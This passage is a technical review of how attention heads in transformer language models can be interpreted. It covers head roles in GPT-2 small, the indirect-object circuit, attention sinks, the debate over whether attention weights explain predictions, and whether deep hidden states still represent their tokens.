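Attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it didn't rise steadily. Layers 0 and 1 attended further back than layers 2 to 4, probably because many of their heads spread their attention over the whole sentence. The head with the longest average distance, head 5.1, was in the middle of the network. It attended 14.2 tokens back on average, in sentences that averaged 27.7 tokens, because it connects repeated phrases.

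To find out what individual heads attend to, Vig and Belinkov collected the sentences that produced the largest attention weights in each head. Three examples come from the last two layers. Head 10.10 attends from a piece of an acronym to the part of the full name that supplies the next letters. Head 11.2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", which helps the model predict the state. Head 11.10 attends from the end of a long noun phrase back to its main noun, which is useful for predicting the verb. All three heads link particular words, whereas the depth claim implies that heads in these layers would attend to topics and tone. Most heads, however, responded to several kinds of pattern.

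### A survey of what all 144 heads write

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what heads write instead of where they attend. For every layer of GPT-2 small, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs just before the multiplication by $W_O$, where the 12 outputs sit side by side in one long vector. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the relative length of a slice estimates how much of the feature comes from that head:

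$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest share and looked at the texts in which they were active. The table summarises what he found.

| Layers | Main kinds of feature | Example head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | Single tokens and word pairs, then particular verbs and fragments of names | 3.0: tokens that have already occurred |
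| 4–9 | Families of related verbs, assertions, phrases about reasoning, time or distance | 7.9: phrases of reasoning and justification |
| 10–11 | Counterfactuals and tense in layer 10; mostly grammatical adjustments and word completions in layer 11 | 11.4: copying a single letter from earlier in the text |

Features became more abstract up to about layer 9 and then less abstract. This supports the claim that heads become more conceptual with depth, but only up to that layer. The later return to concrete words makes sense because the model has to produce one particular token after layer 11. There are exceptions to this pattern, since some heads in the first four layers track the topic of a passage and features for single tokens still occur in late layers.

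The survey has no numerical measure of abstraction, so the trend depends on human judgement. Features in deeper layers were also harder to interpret. Of 30 randomly chosen features per layer, Kissane and colleagues could interpret 97% in layer 0, but 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11. Still, the two studies of GPT-2 small agree on several heads despite using different methods. Both identify head 4.11 as a previous-token head and link 5.1 to repeated phrases. The capital-letter completions found in the outputs of 10.10 also fit its attention to acronyms.

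### Whether one label per head is justified

Attention heads in GPT-2 small usually have more than one role. Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. For example, the features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also helps complete web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, they ablated each head in layer 10 on texts written for each task. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both.

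The 90% figure depends on how broadly a task is defined. All ten of head 5.10's features track context, but the contexts are unrelated, so the survey counted the head as having several roles, though it could also be described as a general context head. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest. The 14 candidates are also uncertain, because a head whose top ten features are related may have other roles among its lower-ranked features.

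Head 10.7 is a well-studied exception. *Copy Suppression* describes one main role for it across all of the model's training text. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's probability. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model. It also explains why studies of narrower tasks found some heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer. In tasks where the right answer is a word copied from earlier in the text, suppressing copying makes that answer less likely.

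Labels can also be too coarse. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.5 needs only one matching token, whereas 5.1 mostly needs at least two. When they replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, 5.1's average attention weight on the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

### How the model picks the right name

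Heads at different depths depend on each other when GPT-2 small predicts which name should end a sentence. The model usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and explained it with a circuit of 26 heads in 7 classes, which they found through causal interventions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested the model on this task and found that it chose the right name for 79.7% of prompts.

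The table gives the main steps. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the second clause, here John.

| Heads | Layers | Attend from → to | Information they move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0, 3 | second "John" → first "John" | This name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5, 6 | second "John" → "went" | This name is a repeat, with a clue to where it first occurred |
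| S-inhibition heads | 7, 8 | final "to" → second "John" | Which name to avoid |
| Name movers | 9–11 | final "to" → "Mary" | The name "Mary" |

The name movers attend from "to" to "Mary", the person who receives the drink. On its own, this pattern would fit the word-linking account, but the sentence does not yet have an indirect object for "to" to link to. The name movers find "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads have changed their queries. The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to "John", but what they collect there is mainly not about the word itself. They collect the information, put there by earlier heads, that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.

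Wang and colleagues knew that the induction heads supplied some information about where the first "John" was in the sentence, but not what that information was. It might have been the token's position in the text or its distance from the second "John". Kissane and colleagues found three features in the output of layer 5 that mattered for the answer, and all three seemed to track whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

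They tested this without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. They measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name over the wrong one, on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting those outputs and 100% is the model's normal preference. In one set of prompts, they changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. This is strong evidence that "and" matters more than position or distance. Since 43% is well above zero, either these outputs carry other useful information, or the model treats "alongside" partly like "and".

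The order of the names also changes what the heads do. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the token after the first "John" is "and", so the induction heads attend directly to it. The same researchers broke down the attention scores along one route through the circuit, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the score for the second name over 100 prompts. These pairs lowered the second name's score when the order was "Mary and John" and raised it when the order was "John and Mary". The label "S-inhibition" therefore describes only the first of head 8.6's two effects here.

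In this circuit, the most abstract information, a name's relation to "and", appears in the middle layers, and the last step copies a name. The name movers are in the same three layers where Vig and Belinkov found the heads that attend most to proper nouns, so the two findings may involve some of the same heads.

### Abstraction by layer in larger models

The pattern may not carry over to larger models, since GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. In an informal analysis of Meta's Llama models, a researcher gave them very short texts and trained classifiers on their internal vectors at each layer. The first model, Llama 3.2 3B, has 28 layers and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Properties of a single thing, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to detect in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two things, such as whether an animal would eat a given food,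 were easiest to detect in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken") in layers 10 to 15.

That is a rise in abstraction with depth, but not a move from syntax to meaning, because the meanings of single words are among the earliest to peak. Tests on grammar were inconclusive. The difference between past, present and future tense was easiest to detect in layers 3 to 5, whereas the difference between simple and perfect tenses became easier to detect until layer 14.

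The researcher then put about 100 words of filler after each short text and read the vectors at the end of the filler. The same information now peaked in deeper layers, although it was no more abstract. Slobodkin and colleagues found a similar effect of distance when they probed BERT. A deep peak can therefore mean that information has travelled a long way through the text.

In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, detection of two-part relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The double peak was clearest in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components. It also appeared in the 80-layer Qwen 2.5 72B, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. The second peak roughly coincides with the layers where information from before the filler is easiest to detect. The model may work out local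 relations first and revise them later using the wider text, but the analysis didn't test this by intervening on the model.

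## Attention spent on separators and first tokens

The search for grammar in BERT excluded the separator markers that the model places after each passage, and the search in GPT-2 small excluded the first token of each sentence. These tokens receive much of the models' attention but carry little or no information about the text's content, so a large attention weight does not always mark an important link.

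### Separators in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to the separator. The separator occurs twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so it would get about 1.6% of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Heads in early layers often attend to the marker at the start of the input, and heads in the deepest layers often attend to full stops and commas. The tokens these heads attend to change clearly with depth, but the change isn't from grammar to concepts.

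Over 90% of the attention from separators goes to the separators themselves. This suggests that they don't collect a summary of the passage for other positions to read, since heads should then attend from the separator to the whole passage. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. They call this a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, in head 8-10, which links objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

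To test this, they calculated the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, its gradients are very small. The formula for the gradient suggests why. Write $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ for the vector that a head moves from source $j$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of the error $L$ with respect to the head's output at destination $i$. Then

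$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i^\top f(x_j)$$

A source with a tiny vector therefore has a tiny gradient, however large its weight. But this test changes one weight at a time, whereas the weights in a real head must sum to 1. Any weight taken away from the separator would have to go to other words, which could change the output a lot.

### Weighting attention by what it carries

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the vectors directly in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They calculated a source's contribution as $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplied by the length of the source's transformed vector $f(x_j)$. Here is an invented example with three sources.

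| Source | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separator | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "chased" | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The separator has eight times the weight of "chased" but contributes half as much.

BERT-base behaves much like this. On the texts that Clark and colleagues used, the separator's contribution was small, and its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, so short vectors offset large weights mostly for markers and punctuation. This probably has little effect on the grammar results, which concern links between words. However, the vectors BERT moves from common words are shorter than those from rare words, with a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while rarity and weight are almost unrelated (0.06). A plot of weights therefore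 overstates how much words like "the" contribute.

The same correction brings attention in translation closer to word alignment. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues included vector length and lowered the best layer's alignment error from 29.8 to 25.0, below the 28.4 of a standard alignment program. For these figures, they paired the attention with the word the system had just produced. When they paired it with the word the system was about to produce, the best error was 41.4, so a good alignment also depends on knowing which word the attention relates to.

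Length is still not the whole story, because vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector extends along the direction of the total output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

Suppose that in the table above, the vectors from "chased" and "the" point the same way and the separator's vector points the opposite way. The output then has length 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.6. The contributions are 1.33 for "chased", 0.33 for "the" and −0.67 for the separator, which add up to 1.

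To compare the measures, they ranked tokens by each one, deleted the vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and the measure that includes direction was the best. They had already excluded tokens that behave like BERT's separator, so raw weights were also a comparatively poor guide for ordinary words.

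### First tokens in models that generate text

An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of attention despite having little meaning. In models that process text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gives the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

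In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 in three Llama 3.1 models. It was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These attention sinks were weakest in the middle layers, whereas in BERT attention to the separator is strongest there, so the depth at which heads are least active differs between models.

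One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B uses the start marker as a sink. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If the vector from the first token (numbered 0) is close to zero, the output is

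$$o_i \approx (1 - \alpha_{i0}) \sum_{j \geq 1} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{i0}}\, f(x_j)$$

The fractions inside the sum are the weights the other tokens would have if the first token were absent. A weight of 0.8 on the first token therefore shrinks the head's output to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The large weight matters because it reduces how strongly the head acts, and it requires no link in meaning between the first token and the token attending to it.

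### Why sinks form

The first token takes this role largely because of its position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to it, but it can't receive information from any other token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed token inserted near the start of the training texts became the sink instead. When that token was inserted more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was the sink.

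Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters and found that a sink formed on the first token even without a start marker. But if the marker was always first in training, the model came to depend on it. Removing the marker at test time reduced the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the hidden states could become too similar to be useful. When they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states if the start marker had been removed. This is weak evidence, because removing a marker that the model depends on may disrupt much else. Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. Models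 trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts had many more, with similar prediction losses.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace sinks mainly to the number of dimensions that attention works in and to the mix of text lengths used in training. They also give sinks a different purpose. In their account, sinks let the model adjust the output of each head and bias some heads towards nearby words. They also traced how many models build a sink:

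1. An early feed-forward network adds enormous values to a few entries of a token's hidden state. In Qwen3 8B this happens in layer 7 of 36.
2. Before each attention calculation, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard length. The enormous entries dominate the result, which is almost the same vector whatever the text.
3. Heads can learn queries that match this near-constant vector.
4. Near the end of the model, one or a few attention or feed-forward components cancel the enormous values.

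Changing how the model rescales hidden states can remove the enormous values without removing the attention sinks, so these values are one way to produce a sink but aren't necessary.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some head in a softmax transformer must form a sink when the task is to output a fixed default until a trigger appears, much as the apostrophe head does. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that sinks can arise because training with softmax tends to concentrate attention weights on a few tokens. The two explanations are compatible, since training could produce a concentrated pattern that then lets heads switch off.

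Attending to the sink only approximates doing nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the sink's vector tends to point against the other tokens' vectors, so it partly cancels what the head collects from many weakly matching words. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that the sink adds a shared vector to the output at every position, and that turning head outputs towards this vector improves performance.

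### What removes them

If heads use sinks to produce little output, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Most of the evidence supports this:

- *No fixed total.* *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with a function that computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. No sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters.
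- *A gate on the output.* *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero. Models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sinks, although they kept softmax.
- *A dummy source.* *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) gave heads in 124-million-parameter models an extra source that stands for no token. The attention moved there from the first token, whose value vector returned to an ordinary size.

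The gate result shows that the pressure softmax creates in training isn't enough to explain sinks, because softmax was still present. But in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, two other kinds of gate left the sink in place when there was no dummy source. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar learned sink that absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

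### Whether weights explain predictions

A separate dispute began in 2019 over whether attention weights show why a model made a particular prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks in which a single attention layer before the output combines the vectors for all the words. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word.

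The rankings agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average agreement with the gradient was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste", but a different set of weights, centred on "was", produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, notably for patients whom the model correctly identified as diabetic, where a few words in the medical notes were decisive.

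Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained part of the network computes the weights, so replacing them by hand for one text at a time doesn't produce another model that would attend that way. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace's weakest agreement came from the hockey and baseball task, which hardly needs attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the weights to be equal, the score on that task fell only from 0.942 to 0.934.

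Next, they successfully trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, although the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's examples without affecting the predictions. To test whether the original weights were more informative, they gave several sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect).

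| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

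The original weights clearly contain useful information about which words matter, except perhaps on the anaemia task, where the alternative weights did equally well. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance, and their own experiments confirm that a model can make the same predictions with quite different attention. Neither side's results support treating a plot of the weights as the only correct explanation of a prediction.

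Both 2019 papers studied small recurrent networks, but a similar problem appears in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines a language model told not to use a particular word. At the point where the model either avoided the word or used it, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Average attention therefore barely differed between obeying and failing, though averaging over heads could hide a few that behave differently.

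Jain and Wallace suspected that the word vectors caused much of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients. In their recurrent networks, each word's vector can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on "waste" isn't necessarily a weight on that word's meaning. When they used a simpler network that computes each vector from only one word, agreement with the gradient on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

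## Whether a position in a deep layer still represents its word

The same objection applies more strongly to transformers, because every layer mixes the positions again. In an attention map, lines connect positions labeled with the input tokens. These labels are accurate for the first layer, but by layer 8, a line from "it" to "animal" connects two hidden states that seven layers have changed. Reading the line as a link between words assumes that each hidden state still represents the token beside it.

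### How a position takes in other content

Leaving out the rescaling steps, a layer changes the hidden state $x_i$ in two stages:

$$a_i = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_O W^{h}_V\, x_j \qquad\qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = a_i + F(a_i)$$

The sums run over the layer's heads $h$ and the source positions $j$, and $F$ is the feed-forward network. The heads add content from other positions, and the feed-forward network can add information that isn't in the text, such as the city where a landmark stands.

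Suppose a head in layer 1 copies information from "animal" to "it", and a head in layer 2 attends from "tired" to "it". The second head's attention map links "tired" with "it", although the information the head moves may be mostly about the animal. Weighting attention by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, doesn't fix this, because the length of the vector from "it" doesn't show which words contributed to that vector.

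In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used gradients to estimate how strongly hidden states and input tokens affect the output of each attention head in BERT-base. The estimates for the hidden states entering a head closely followed its attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. The estimates for the original input tokens diverged from the weights, especially after layer 4. Heads in the first layers attend mostly to positions before the current one, and most heads in later layers attend to positions after it. Yet the input tokens that affect the later heads come from both sides much more evenly, because the positions after the current one already contain information from earlier words.

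### Recovering words from BERT's hidden states

Saying that a hidden state still represents its word can mean that one can identify the token from it, or that most of it comes from that token. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested both in BERT-base in *On Identifiability in Transformers* and got very different answers.

For the first test, they ran 408 short texts through the model, with 21,723 tokens in all. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden states back to the model's starting vectors, then picked the starting vector closest to the map's output among the tokens of the same text. This identified 93% of tokens from the last layer, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

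Picking the starting vector closest to the hidden state, which requires no training, identified the token well up to layer 4, and then accuracy declined steadily. The information about the token was still there, but in a different form. A map trained on layer 1 identified less than 70% of tokens correctly in layers 11 and 12. But a map trained on layer 12 did better on most earlier layers than on layer 12 itself, so the form doesn't change completely.

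The test that produced the 93% figure was fairly easy. The candidates are only the tokens of one text. The starting vectors also include each token's position, so the map could succeed partly by recovering the position. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, which would limit how much this helps.

For the second test, they calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to each input token:

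$$c^{(\ell)}_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial x^{(\ell)}_i / \partial x^{(0)}_j \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert \partial x^{(\ell)}_i / \partial x^{(0)}_m \rVert}$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x^{(0)}_j$ is the starting vector of token $j$. The shares add up to 1, and $c^{(\ell)}_{ii}$ is the share of the position's own token.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
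| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts average 58 tokens, so if all tokens had equal shares, each would have about 1.7%. After layer 12, the token's own share is roughly six times that, but almost nine-tenths of the hidden state's sensitivity is to other tokens. This is compatible with recovering 93% of tokens, because picking out one token among 58 takes only about six bits of information. The map could still identify the original token at many positions where another token had the largest share.

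From layer 4 onwards, most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own token than pronouns, determiners and prepositions do.

A word's nearest neighbours contribute most to its position at every depth, but distant words gain importance in deeper layers. In a sentence about a business that "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy", the position of "fit" takes in information mostly from its neighbours in the early layers. Towards the last layers, it takes in more from its object, "strategy", and from the matching "fit" in a paraphrase that follows. This is only one example, but the grammatical relation becomes important later than it would if syntax came first.

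Brunner and colleagues also proved that attention weights usually aren't unique in long texts. For example, if three sources have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their value vectors, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 2, so the choice between them could not affect anything later in the model. In BERT the value vectors have 64 entries, and the problem arises once a text has more than 64 tokens. When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared. This fits Clark and colleagues' view that such attention does nothing. The proof limits what can be concluded from the weights, but they still correctly describe the calculation the model performed.

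### Words made of several tokens

When a word spans several tokens, a position may have to stop representing its token in order to represent the word. Meta's Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied such words in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. For every layer, they trained linear probes that use one hidden state to predict the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. The probes chose from the model's whole vocabulary, which is 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.

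The probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers when they read the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token word or name. For example, the probes soon can't recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars". The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens while it forms a representation of the whole.

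To find individual cases, they gave every sequence of $n$ tokens a score $\psi$:

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{outside}}}{2n+1}$$

Each $D$ measures how much the probability that the probes assign to the correct token falls between layers 1 and 9. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop when the probe at the last token predicts that token itself. $D_{\text{inside}}$ and $D_{\text{outside}}$ sum the drops when the probes at each position predict the two tokens before it. $D_{\text{inside}}$ covers the tokens that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{outside}}$ covers the rest. In an article about Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" and "twists" scored highest.

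The method extracted about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2 when applied to 500 Wikipedia articles. 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is therefore clear as an average effect, but the score detects individual words poorly.

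These results look worse for token identity than BERT's 93%, but the tests differ a lot. Choosing from a whole vocabulary is much harder than choosing among the tokens of one text. BERT also outputs words at their own positions, while Llama outputs the next token, so keeping the current token is less useful for Llama's task. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. The information could have a different form at the ends of words, which probes trained on all kinds of token might miss.

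Because of erasure, an attention line to "astern" is misleading if the label refers to the token. But if the position now represents "northeastern", the line does link to a word, and it would be useful for heads to attend to the ends of words. So the word-linking account works better here for whole words than for tokens.

### From ravens and birds to a claim of failure

A team at the University of Hamburg first used attention to detect a relation of meaning and later concluded that this kind of analysis doesn't work. In the first study, Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, looked at hypernymy, the relation between a kind and a broader category, such as raven and bird. They wrote sentences of three types:

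- true pairs, as in "I like ravens and other animals"
- false pairs with an equally general second noun, as in "I like ravens and other people"
- pairs of similar things, as in "I like ravens and other crows"

For each sentence, they recorded the attention between the two nouns in each of 144 BERT heads. (They call the model BERT-large, but 12 layers of 12 heads is the size of BERT-base.) A simple classifier given these 144 numbers identified the type of sentence with 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It distinguished true pairs from pairs of similar things with 84% accuracy, so similarity of meaning alone can't explain the result.

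Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may mainly distinguish sensible sentences from absurd ones. They reply that it also separated the two absurd types from each other, with 85% accuracy. This is a reasonable answer, but those types contain different nouns, and the classifier may have used the nouns instead of the relation. Each pair could also appear in five sentence patterns, and they don't report keeping a pair's sentences together when they split the data, so some test pairs may also have appeared in the training data.

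The result doesn't fit the usual view that attention links related words very well, because attention between the nouns seemed lower overall for true pairs. Regneri and colleagues suggest that high attention here is a response to an unexpected combination.

All three also wrote the second paper, with Janick Edinger. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) give the example of a head that attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog", which people might take as a sign that the head tracks hypernymy. They conclude that such readings fail because hidden states in deeper layers no longer correspond to individual tokens. In support, they report that the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had "dropped substantially" by the middle layers. They also report that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token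 embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores. They give no figures for either result and don't specify the models or layers.

The first result wouldn't establish the conclusion even with figures, because cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, and a vector can change direction a lot without losing information. Suppose one word starts as (1, 0) and another as (−1, 0), and a layer adds (0, 5) to both. Each now has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with its starting vector, but the first coordinate still identifies the word. BERT behaves somewhat like this. Comparing hidden states directly with starting vectors identified tokens less and less well after layer 4, but the trained linear map still identified 93% of them in the last layer. Abdelhalim and colleagues didn't try to recover the tokens.

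They also argue that feed-forward networks and rescaling break the connection between layers, because both change the vectors non-linearly. But earlier content can survive a non-linear step, because it stays in the residual stream.

The second result, if it holds up, is a good argument against judging attention maps by eye. A head that always attends to the next position gives much the same map whatever the words are, and an observer can easily mistake that pattern for grammar. Careful studies already guard against this. For example, Clark and colleagues used position rules and a BERT with random weights as baselines. Abdelhalim and colleagues don't cite the 2024 study or repeat its classification with shuffled embeddings, so they haven't shown that the study's 75% is an artefact.

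The other half of their paper, on predicting a word's properties from its input embedding, does include numerical results. They write that shuffled property lists scored nearly as well as real ones, but in their table the shuffled lists scored less than half as well on all three data sets (0.10 against 0.25 on one). Their general advice to test assumptions is sound, but the claim that attention maps fail because token identity is lost remains unproven.

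### Which words stay stable

In BERT, nouns and verbs keep more of their own information than pronouns do, which suggests that labeling a position by its word is more reliable for some words than for others. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* that, in general, words with little information of their own absorb it from words with more. They tested ten models, from BERT-base to recent ones such as Qwen3.6 27B and OLMo 3 32B, on 800 words in 16 categories.

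To estimate how much information a word carries, they put it into 150 multiple-choice questions, such as one about its gender. They measured how far it moved the model's answers away from the average:

$$I_w = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{r=1}^{150} \text{JS}\left(y_{r,w}\,\Vert\,\bar{y}_r\right)$$

Here $y_{r,w}$ is the set of answer probabilities for word $w$ in question $r$, and $\bar{y}_r$ is their average over all 800 words. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Rare words and those with specific meanings, such as "Newton", generally scored higher than common or vague ones. Because each word is compared with the average, its score depends partly on which other words are in the list.

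To measure absorption, Cho and colleagues inserted each word into the same 128 sentences and compared its hidden states across the sentences in every layer. If a word absorbs a lot of context, these hidden states should have a low cosine similarity with each other. In most models and layers, words with more information had more stable hidden states than words such as "he". The pattern remained when they used only two-token words, and when they removed ungrammatical sentences.

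A position's hidden state can be stable across sentences without retaining the original token. The last position of "Marie Curie", for example, could lose its token information early, as Feucht and colleagues describe, and still have a similar hidden state in every sentence because it represents the same person. This may be enough for the word-linking account, which depends on the position representing the word or name consistently.

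Absorption is also selective. Cho and colleagues ran the models on pairs such as "Newton, he", saved the hidden state at "he", patched it into questions about "he" on its own, and measured how much the answers changed. Male names changed "he" more than they changed "she". Nouns for people and animals changed "who" more than "which", and whether a noun was singular or plural affected how much it changed "is" and "are". The word-linking account predicts these kinds of relation, and patching provides causal evidence for them. However, the researchers measured only the size of the change, so the results don't establish that "he" took on the meaning of "Newton".

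### Heads as pairs of directions

Cho and colleagues explain these tendencies by splitting a head's two circuits into simpler parts. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, rewrites any matrix as a sum of terms that each connect one direction with another:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_m \lambda_m\, q_m k_m^\top \qquad\qquad W_O W_V = \sum_m \omega_m\, o_m v_m^\top$$

The directions $q_m$, $k_m$, $o_m$ and $v_m$ are called singular vectors, and the numbers $\lambda_m$ and $\omega_m$ give the strength of each term. The attention score from destination $i$ to source $j$, apart from scaling, is then

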